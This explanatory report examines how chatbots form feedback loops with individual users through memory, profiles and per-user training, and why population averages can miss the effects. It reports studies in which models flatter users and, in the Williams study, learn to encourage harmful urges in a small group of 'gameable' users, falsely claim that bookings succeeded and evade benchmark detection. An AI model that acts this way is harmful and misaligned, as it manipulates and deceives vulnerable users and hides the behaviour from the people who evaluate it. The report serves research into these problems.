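# Personal feedback loops in conversational AI and why population averages can miss their effects

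## What a personal feedback loop is and how its effects are usually measured

A personal feedback loop is a cycle between one person and one chatbot in which the chatbot adapts its replies to the person, the person changes in response, and those changes affect what the person says next. "Chatbot" here means any conversational system that runs on a language model, from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to companion apps. Researchers study these loops because small shifts in what someone believes or does could add up over months, even if no single reply looks wrong. How often that happens to real users is an open question, partly because the usual measurements describe large groups of people or single replies, while a loop has to be tracked in one person over time.

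*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In a narrower version invented for this report, Ruth asks a chatbot whether she can still trust a friend who has cancelled dinner twice.

Ruth first discloses the two dinners and, when the chatbot asks, an old quarrel about money. From this the system infers that she feels slighted and half expects people to let her down. It tailors its reply accordingly, acknowledging that late cancellations hurt and suggesting that the friend is either overworked or losing interest. Ruth ignores the first explanation and writes that the second sounds exactly right, so the next reply develops it. A week later she returns and asks why her friend treats her this way, having previously asked whether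 she could trust her friend. Any direct answer to the new question assumes that the friend does treat her this way, which nobody established in the first week.

This can happen without any bad replies. Li and colleagues point out that each response can acknowledge distress, offer a plausible interpretation and avoid prohibited content while alternatives become harder to consider. They present their scenario as an illustration and don't claim evidence that chatbots generally behave this way. The same cycle can also help the user. Suppose the chatbot asks what the friend said when she cancelled. Ruth doesn't know, so she phones her friend, and the following week she asks the chatbot about a birthday present.

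*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a paper on how false beliefs grow in conversations with chatbots, separates four paths of influence in such a cycle. The chatbot's messages can influence the user's later messages, and the user's can influence the chatbot's. Each side's earlier messages can also influence its own later ones. This self-influence makes it harder to assign blame, because Ruth might also become suspicious by writing in a diary.

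The paper also states that effects accumulate only if the influence of one message lasts until the next. Suppose each conversation adds one point to Ruth's distrust, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains when she next opens the app. Over many conversations, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) points. If *r* is 0.2, the total is 1.25 points, hardly more than a single conversation adds, but if *r* is 0.9, it is 10 points.

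*Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated a personal feedback loop by having GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 conversations. Paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other. Because no human took part, the result is evidence of how the model adapts to a paranoid user, but very weak evidence of how a person would respond to the model.

### Four places that can hold the adaptation

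A language model writes by computing the probability of each possible next word given the text so far, written p(next word | previous words). *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines a personalised model as one in which this probability also depends on the user, written p(next word | previous words, user). Building such a model raises the practical question of where the system stores information about the user.

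For each reply, the model takes as input everything Ruth and the chatbot have written so far in the current conversation. Because chat works this way, a chatbot with no other record of her can still form a loop with her for as long as the conversation lasts.

**Memory** is information from earlier conversations that the product stores and gives to the model in later ones. ChatGPT has kept a list of saved details since April 2024. Since April 2025 it has also compiled memories from past chats in the background, a process that OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes. Claude's memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026).

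Users ask for few of these records. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from a pool of 80 people who had donated their data. They found no explicit request to remember anything in 96% of cases, and 52% of entries held psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and the study used a keyword search to identify requests and GPT-4o to label psychological information, so the shares could easily differ with other users or methods. They also found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. This is reassuring about invented facts, but it does not break a loop, because an accurate note of what Ruth believed in week three still carries that belief into week eight.

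A **user profile** is a standing description of the person, which the system may take from a form, the user's own instructions or inference. ChatGPT's custom instructions are a simple example. In practice, profiles and memory can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a memory summary that looks much like a profile, giving a high-level view of what the product may use to personalise replies. The useful difference is that a profile can stay fixed while memory grows with each conversation.

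A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A developer could adjust them for each user, usually through a small set of added weights called an adapter. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) reviews this option among others. Training an adapter for every user takes a lot of computation, so *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) proposes generating adapters directly from a user's profile.

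Most products do not retrain a model on each user. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who explained, when Claude 3 was current, that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file. OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but the setting's name suggests that this training feeds a shared model. One exception is Engram, which launched publicly in 2026 and trains models on customer-specific information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, though it focuses on organisations.

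When people say a chatbot "has learned" something about them, they are usually describing text that the product adds to the input of an unchanged model. This helps researchers, because anyone with access to the system can read that text, remove it or swap it for another user's, and compare the replies.

### From the filter bubble to the chatbot

Worry about such loops is older than chatbots. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "echo chamber" in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, to describe how personalised ranking could surround each person with agreeable material. Later research produced mixed results, partly because researchers had not settled on what to test, and a study can support the claim under one definition and refute it under another. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn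 and Bengani, 2023) collects definitions that range from Pariser's "unique universe of information for each of us" to a decline over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations.

They proposed dropping the metaphors and measuring three things: what the system shows, what the user engages with, and what the user thinks. This gives three causal links to test: engagement affects what the system shows next, what it shows affects what the user thinks, and what the user thinks affects what the user engages with. They found support for each link in at least one setting. For instance, bots that researchers programmed to watch partisan videos received more of them, and watching more Fox News had a modest effect on voting. But the effects tended to be small or to depend on context, and studies had measured the three variables so differently that nobody could combine the results to show a complete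 loop.

The framework applies quite directly to Ruth. The replies are what the system shows, her follow-up questions are what she engages with, and her trust in her friend is what she thinks. A full loop requires a change in what the user thinks. If the chatbot agrees with Ruth more each week but her opinion of her friend stays the same, the result is evidence of sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant) but not of a loop. Stray and colleagues add that loops reach a limit because people have limited time and other sources of information, which for Ruth might include a sister who likes the friend.

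Li and colleagues set feed and chatbot side by side along similar lines:

| Step | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, time spent on a post | Requests, corrections, disclosures, return visits |
| Inference | Likely interests | Goals, beliefs, personal circumstances |
| Personalisation | Choosing and ordering existing posts | Framing, explanations, questions and advice tailored to the user |
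| Influence | Exposure, social feedback, visible group norms | Reassurance, recommendations, dialogue |
| Updating | Revised ranking and the user's next selection | Revised context or memory and the user's next request |

They suspect that observation, adaptation and renewed influence connect more closely in the chatbot's version of the cycle, which they call "feedback-loop tightening". Four features make this plausible to them. The most important is probably generation. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument that answers the objection Ruth raised ten seconds ago. Semantic inference, the use of what her words mean, is nearly as important. A feed registers that she scrolled past something, while a chatbot may receive her reason in a full sentence, and can ask for it if she leaves it out.

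Persistent memory extends the process across sessions and preserves mistaken assumptions along with useful ones. This seems a weaker contrast with feeds, which also keep long records of behaviour. The fourth feature is use across many domains. If Ruth also consults the same chatbot about work, shopping and her family, an inference from the conversations about her friend could affect its advice about a colleague.

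Li and colleagues state that this is a hypothesis about design, and they report no measured difference between the two technologies. The comparison may not always favour the chatbot, because a feed brings the approval of other people and Ruth's chatbot does not. Li and colleagues cite research in which positive feedback on moral outrage made users more likely to express outrage later.

### The usual instruments

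Four kinds of measurement supply most of what companies and researchers know about effects on users.

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike on average before it begins. The difference in their mean outcomes afterwards is the average effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports such a trial on relationship advice, which makes it unusually close to Ruth's case. For five days, 992 participants talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot retained nothing between sessions, another's received a growing summary of the earlier conversations, and a third's received the same summary of an intake questionnaire every day. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference in means of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how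 widely people's scores spread).

Of the trial's three groups, only the memory group had stored information that could carry a change in the user from one day to the next, because the profile group's questionnaire summary never changed. But every group, including the non-personalised one, had a loop within each session, so the trial estimates what memory or a profile adds to an existing loop. Akbulut and colleagues report that repeated exposure accounted for several changes over time more than personalisation did. This is compatible with loops that have no effect and also with loops that work mainly within a single conversation. The comparison between groups cannot separate these possibilities because everyone talked to a chatbot.

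In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same questions in two or more rounds. If the same people answer each time, subtracting each person's earlier score from their later one gives their within-person change. If every round draws a fresh sample, the survey shows only the population distribution, which is how many people have each score, regardless of who they are. Ruth's growing distrust would be visible in the first design, provided someone looked at individual rows, but in the second a stranger's growing trust could cancel it out.

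Companies rely heavily on product metrics, which usually combine data from many users or conversations into one number, such as mean satisfaction or the share of flagged chats. Scores on a set of test cases also reduce many results to one number. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's figures for its 2026 memory system, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year and adherence to preferences rising from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI set out to measure whether ChatGPT carries context forward, follows preferences and keeps its information current. A system that perfectly recalled Ruth's distrust of her friend and respected her wish not to hear excuses for the friend would score well on these measures.

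In safety tests of single replies, a tester submits a prompt, sometimes with a few earlier turns, and grades the answer against a rule. This is a sound way to catch dangerous instructions or abuse, but in Ruth's case each reply would probably pass when graded on its own. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for safety work that underestimates such cumulative harms.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

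Discussions of personal feedback loops often conflate two claims. One is that these loops change what some users believe or do. The other is that current measurements would not detect such changes if they occurred.

Whether chatbots affect individual users and whether the usual studies can detect such effects are separate questions. If chatbots pushed every user the same way by a large enough amount, an ordinary randomised trial would detect it. A study method can also be too insensitive to detect individual effects even if there are none. Stray and colleagues suggest that the effects of recommender systems may be small for most people and occasionally much larger for a few, in which case research on averages could miss the larger effects. That possibility is a reason to look for these people, but it doesn't make their existence more likely.

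Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty of detecting accumulated harm is not evidence that the harm is absent. A population average that shows no change is evidence against individual effects only to the extent that it is more likely without them than with them. If it is about equally likely either way, it should barely change anyone's view, whether they started out worried or relaxed.

The two claims also require different studies. To show that loops change people, researchers need human participants, a suitable comparison and measurements of the same individuals over time. They can start checking the measurement methods without participants. A statistician can add an effect of known size to simulated records for a few hundred people like Ruth, run the usual analysis and see whether it detects the effect.

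## How memory and training fit a chatbot to one user

Most products adapt to Ruth by adding text to the model's input, without changing the model itself. Training still matters, because the model's weights determine how it uses that text.

### How a note about the user changes a reply

Suppose that after a month of conversations about her friend, Ruth asks whether to lend her cousin some money. The product searches what it has stored about her and finds a sentence saying that people close to her have let her down. It adds this sentence to the prompt, which is the full text the model receives, including the company's general instructions and Ruth's question. The added sentence may make the model more likely to warn her about relatives who never repay than it would be if a stranger asked the same question. The new conversation then becomes part of her history, and the next summary may record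 that she has doubts about her cousin as well.

OpenAI has published pairs of ChatGPT replies, with and without memory, that show how much an answer can change. In one pair, a user wants to fill a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested the Marina Bay skyline, Chinatown and several food markets. With memory, it gave a full day to a bird park and a night safari, advised against cramped seating and made strong air conditioning a requirement for any hotel, though the user's question mentioned none of these things. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, and the personalization in it is harmless. Using personal knowledge is riskier when the user asks who was at fault in a quarrel.

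In late 2026 ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI, it looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve a reply. Users can correct or delete what it remembers, but gaps in these controls can let a feedback loop continue. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but it may not include everything that shaped it, so Ruth could not be sure why the chatbot warned her about her cousin.

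Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. On its ChatGPT help page, OpenAI specifies a default only for healthcare and other regulated workspaces, where its newest memory system is off until an administrator enables it. Before the 2026 redesign, the technology site BGR reported that ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except the EU. Other assistants can draw on records from outside the chat. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that Meta's AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

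### Agreement with and without a user's history

Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State studied whether a real user's history makes a model more agreeable. They recruited 38 students from 11 US colleges to use a study website instead of their usual chatbot for two weeks. The site ran GPT-4.1 Mini and kept one continuous conversation per student. On average, each student made 90 queries on ten different days, about coursework, code, food, stress and other topics.

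The researchers then asked five models ten new questions taken from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where readers judge a poster's conduct. They chose posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. In one post, a cancelled flight leaves two friends at an airport for 17 hours, and the one with a visa goes to a hotel alone. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" Another model, GPT-4o, checked whether each reply suggested, even mildly, that the user had done anything wrong. If it didn't, the reply counted as agreement.

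Each model answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile based on that conversation. To make a profile, the researchers had a model read the conversation in chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep updating a description, up to 20 sentences long, of the student's personality.

| Model | Agreement with no history | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
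|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are percentage points from a regression that also includes gender and political views, so adding them to the baseline gives only a rough total. By that estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro faulted the user in most replies without a profile and in a minority with one. All five models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, showed no significant change. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or this model may just respond to other triggers.

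Surprisingly, a 20-sentence profile usually had a larger effect than the conversation it came from. A likely reason is that the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to use the student's personality traits in the reply, while the prompt with the raw conversation did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction matters more than the information. This makes the result hard to apply to commercial products, which have their own instructions and ways of building memory. The researchers could not test those products' memory because the companies don't offer it through the interface that researchers use.

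Some of the effect did not depend on the students' own conversations. When the researchers replaced a student's conversation with unrelated chats of the same length, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model often produced gibberish when given long inputs and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the student conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones.

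A student's gender, politics and the accuracy of the model's picture of their personality also did not predict how much agreement rose, although a sample of 38 could have revealed only large differences. The models seem to have become more lenient with users in general when they had notes on them, which is different from learning that Ruth in particular likes to hear that she is right. But general leniency could be enough to feed a personal loop. If a chatbot confirms both Ruth's suspicion of her friend and another user's blind faith in his, the two users' views move in opposite directions.

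The agreement rates are not reliable error rates, because Reddit's readers judged the original posts, before the researchers shortened them, removed personal details and turned romantic partners into friends. In one edited post, the person judged to be at fault wants to leave a Super Bowl party with under two minutes left in a decided game because of work the next morning, which is a minor offense at most. GPT-4o's classifications also matched the majority of three human judges only 81.5% of the time. The questions were the same with and without history, so either problem could explain the differences in the table only if it affected the two sets of replies differently.

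The students judged political mirroring by rating how closely each model's policy explanations matched their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's conversation in the prompt and once without. Including the conversation made no significant difference on average. Claude's ratings rose by 0.18 and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell by 0.04.

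The average hid the fact that the models mainly mirrored the politics of students who had revealed their views. The researchers had also asked each model to describe the student's politics, and the student to rate the description's accuracy on a five-point scale. Each step up the scale was associated with a rise in similarity of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate description ranked two steps above no guess, a difference in similarity of about 0.4 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Students rated Claude's description at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%.

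Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences would have appeared without memory, because a model can propose different policies when it receives the same prompt twice. No student compared two explanations that both came from a model without history, so the 48% doesn't measure how often memory changes political answers.

Jain and colleagues studied only how the chatbot adapted to the students. They did not measure whether more agreement or political answers closer to the students' own views affected them.

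### Training on one person's ratings

A note in the prompt can only draw on behaviour the model has already learned in training. To fit the model's weights to Ruth, a developer would need to know which replies she prefers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training with the people who had supplied the preferences. Such tests are rare because researchers usually use another language model in place of the user.

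In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated replies from 21 models for a dataset called PRISM. In September 2025, 530 of them returned to talk with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The generic version was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pooled version was trained further on everyone's ratings together, and the personal version on ratings linked to the individuals who gave them. The prompted version had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

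The pooled version used a method called direct preference optimisation. Each example consists of a prompt, a reply A that somebody preferred and a reply B that they liked less. Training compares how far each reply has gained or lost probability since the start:

*m* = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that controls how far training can move the model from the original. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce −log σ(*m*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as A becomes more probable relative to B.

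For the personal version, the researchers placed ten extra vectors (lists of numbers) in front of each participant's prompt, where they act like ten made-up words. Each person's vectors are a different mixture of one shared set, so training on one person's data can also improve the model for others with similar taste. Training now minimizes a weighted sum, α × (loss with the person's own vectors) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic set). The generic set lets the model serve new users. Training also changes the weights that all users share, so even this version is only partly specific to each user.

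| Version of Llama | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's ratings, and linking those ratings to individuals added about 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the four versions after talking with them, their rankings of personal and pooled training did not differ significantly. PRISM holds only about 46 ratings per person (68,371 ratings from 1,500 people), which is not much to learn someone's taste from, so a company with years of a user's chats might well do better.

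The prompted version's poor results are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because people liked longer replies and its replies were shorter. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic version and 355 for the two trained ones. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted version's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, but the personal version still had a significant lead over the generic one.

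GPT-5.4 also scored the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Compared with the two versions without extra training, the trained versions scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend with shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Holding length and the other traits constant, participants' approval was 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the increase in each trait gives about 2.2 points of approval for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, people mainly rewarded concrete advice, but they also rewarded flattery, and training increased both.

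This comparison groups personal and pooled training together, so it does not show that individual tuning makes a model more sycophantic than ordinary tuning does. The experiment also covers only one turn of the feedback cycle. The ratings were two years old, the average participant spent 52 minutes on the study, and the developers trained the models once, without training another on ratings from people the flattering model had already influenced.

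### Why approval can reward changing the user

User-feedback training repeats the cycle, usually with one shared model for everybody:

1. People use the current model, and some of them press thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. The developer collects these conversations and their ratings.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that replies like the approved ones become more probable and replies like the disapproved ones less so.
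4. The developer releases the adjusted model, and people rate its replies.

Companies have an incentive to train models on user ratings because the ratings are free, paid annotators are expensive, and a model that users like is good for business. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites several accounts of developers who retrain on real conversations, and OpenAI used thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery. Repeated retraining creates a problem because the people who rate each new model have already talked with the old one.

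Ruth's approval in any week depends on the reply and on her state of mind that week, which depends partly on earlier replies. A system trained to collect as much approval as possible over many weeks can therefore increase her thumbs-up ratings by giving her better replies or by making her easier to please, and the total doesn't show which happened.

Some invented figures show how the second route can earn more approval. Suppose Ruth approves of 60% of replies that help her find out why her friend cancelled, but only 50% of replies that feed her suspicion, because she still likes her friend. After three weeks of replies that feed her suspicion, she comes to agree with them and approves of 90% from then on. Over ten weekly conversations, the helpful replies earn an expected 10 × 0.6 = 6 thumbs up, while the replies that feed her suspicion earn 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8. Training on the ten-week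 total would favour the second kind, even though they do worse at first and Ruth loses a friend. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, because training strengthens whatever earned approval.

In a 2020 paper on hidden incentives in machine learning, Krueger and colleagues used the term auto-induced distributional shift for the general problem of a system changing the data it will later receive. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to show that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement can shift people's preferences. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers in this tradition expect manipulation to be worst when systems are trained to maximise long-term reward. For example, a system trained on one week at a time would choose the helpful reply for Ruth in week one, because 60% is higher than 50%, and she would never reach the state in which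 she approves of 90%.

Another danger of training one reply at a time comes from users who are already suspicious when they arrive. They approve of the suspicious reply more from the start, so if the conversation contains clues about who they are, training can teach the model to treat them differently even if its replies haven't changed anyone.

### A model that singled out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues set out to see whether this happens. They built four settings in which a user might reward a bad reply:

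| Setting | The simulated user | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to an urge such as drug use or violence | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the risks |
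| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for these settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated most of the users and rated the replies, but GPT-4o-mini replaced it in the advice setting, where the smaller model had not been realistic enough. The model being trained was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. At the start, it behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some in the advice setting.

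Direct preference optimisation needs two replies to compare, but a thumbs-up button rates only one. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. In each round they collected new conversations, kept those with especially high or low ratings, and used them to update the model's weights. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

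At this stage, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people value a hard truth, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users, whom a model can get to approve of harmful replies, had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and gave sensible feedback.

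Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the model was given two situations that differed only in the user's character traits, and its replies differed accordingly. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank. Nor did the effect depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it, since other differences between the descriptions worked equally well as cues.

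The 98% of users who vote down bad advice protect the gameable minority only if the model has to treat everyone alike. Encouraging everyone's urges would lose the majority's approval, while giving everyone good advice would miss some approval from the minority. A model that can tell the two groups apart from the text it is given avoids both losses by giving each group the response it approves of.

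Both behaviours sit in a single set of weights that all users share, and text about the user determines which one appears. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and they suggest that a product's memory could provide that input. Dash and colleagues often found psychological information in ChatGPT's memories, so the material for such an input exists. A model can treat Ruth differently without being retrained on her if it has learned from people like her and receives a note saying that she is one of them.

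The 2% experiment demonstrates targeting rather than a change in the user, because each therapy conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and the user had the urge before the chatbot replied. The closest thing to changing the user comes from the advice setting, where the model's reply affected what the person did and therefore how they felt about the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues themselves call that setting unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where the incentive to shape a user should be stronger, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they had seen with one or two steps. They did not test whether training on user feedback would produce a ten-week strategy like the one in Ruth's example.

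### How safety training and filtering fared

To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they hardly reduced the behaviour in the therapy setting.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter: one used a general instruction, one a list of principles, and one a five-point harm score, while the fourth kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed much of the bad material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming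 that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never realise that the model influenced them in this way, whereas they would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the damage. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and often found no difference from the original model even when every user in training had been gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference at all. The benchmark questions don't include a description of a vulnerable person, so they never trigger the behaviour. The added safety data made the benchmarks more misleading, because it improved scores while leaving the therapy behaviour largely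 intact. The nearly identical pairs of situations did expose the problem, which is why replaying a prompt with different user information works as an audit method.

The model's written reasoning was not much help either. The researchers let a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, then compared its reasoning for gameable and non-gameable versions of the same person. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. This finding rests on reading examples, and Williams and colleagues are cautious about it because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

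### What real people's ratings add

Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with real users, which would have meant exposing people to harmful models whose advice they might follow. Relying on simulated users is a particular weakness here because the 2% result concerns a few unusual people, and simulations can match a group's overall preferences while misjudging those of its members. Kirk and colleagues found this in 2026 when they had GPT-4o play each participant in their human experiment. The simulated participants preferred the four versions of Llama in almost the same proportions as the real ones. But they picked an individual's favourite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations and 40% when they read that person's transcripts, compared with 25% for guessing. Real participants' ratings agreed with their own rankings 69% of the time.

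However, the simulation's result needs only modest assumptions. Some real users must reward replies that harm them, and something in their messages or memories must identify them as such users. Both conditions seem likely to hold somewhere in a large user base. The simulation doesn't show how strong the signal would be in real thumbs ratings, which are sparse and noisy. A vulnerable user may press the button for many reasons, or never press it.

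Some evidence from humans supports parts of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn what misleads people in general but not how to target a particular person. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings from ordinary people on at least four continents pushed a model towards flattery, though sycophancy rose by only half a point on a ten-point scale. They did not test whether more dependent or gullible participants received worse replies than the rest.

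## How repeated conversations can shift a user's beliefs

A flattering reply changes what Ruth believes only if she treats it as evidence. Careless people might treat almost any reply as evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly and simulated her conversations with a flattering chatbot.

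### One round of conversation

The model's user is unsure which of two answers to a question is true. To put Ruth in her place, suppose that her friend is either losing interest in her or just overworked, that Ruth thinks the two equally likely, and that the friend is in fact overworked. Each round has four steps:

1. Ruth states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her beliefs. When she is 60% suspicious, she voices suspicion 60% of the time.
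2. The chatbot privately collects two facts about the friend. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever best supports the opinion Ruth has just stated, true or not.
4. Ruth revises her belief.

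The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a round is sycophantic. Ruth knows how reliable the facts are, but she assumes that every round is impartial. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, her belief changes like this:

new odds = old odds × P(fact | losing interest) / P(fact | overworked)

The odds are the probability that the friend is losing interest divided by the probability that she is overworked. A damning fact has probability 3/5 if the friend is losing interest and 2/5 if she is overworked, so it multiplies the odds by 3/2. A reassuring fact multiplies them by 2/3.

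Here are three rounds in which Ruth happens to voice suspicion each time and the chatbot is always sycophantic (π = 1):

| Round | Chance that Ruth voices suspicion | Chatbot reports | Odds afterwards | Ruth's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A damning fact | 3 : 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | A damning fact | 9 : 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | A damning fact | 27 : 8 | 77% |

The chatbot has no goal of making Ruth suspicious. Had she voiced trust in round 2, it would have supported that instead, and she would have returned to 50%. But each confirmation makes her more likely to state the same opinion next time, so an early run of luck tends to grow. If the chatbot stays fully sycophantic, a user who has reached 77% has about a 97% chance of ending up convinced of the falsehood. (This figure comes from treating her odds as a random walk in which each step depends on her current belief.)

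### What 10,000 conversations showed

Chandra and colleagues raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. They counted the users who became at least 99% confident in the falsehood at any point. Reaching that confidence takes 12 more damning facts than reassuring ones.

With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users became convinced of the falsehood, because most facts point to the truth. Even with unlimited rounds, the chance would be only (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. At 100% sycophancy, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood, and the other half became convinced of the truth only because they happened to lean that way early on.

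At 10% sycophancy, the rate was already significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. It was still low, consistent with the random-walk calculation, which gives a chance of about 3% even with unlimited rounds. The count also includes users who crossed the 99% line and later came back, which matters when sycophancy is low. A user who is sure of the falsehood receives a damning fact in every sycophantic round and in 2/5 of the impartial ones, or π + 0.4(1 − π) of all rounds. If π is above 1/6, this share is more than half and the replies keep her sure of the falsehood, while below 1/6 they gradually lead her back to the truth. As a rough estimate of sycophancy in real models, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found rates of 50% to 70%.

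They also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled people too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Its errors don't follow the user's opinion, so they partly cancel out. The difference in how many people the two chatbots misled is the effect of the feedback loop.

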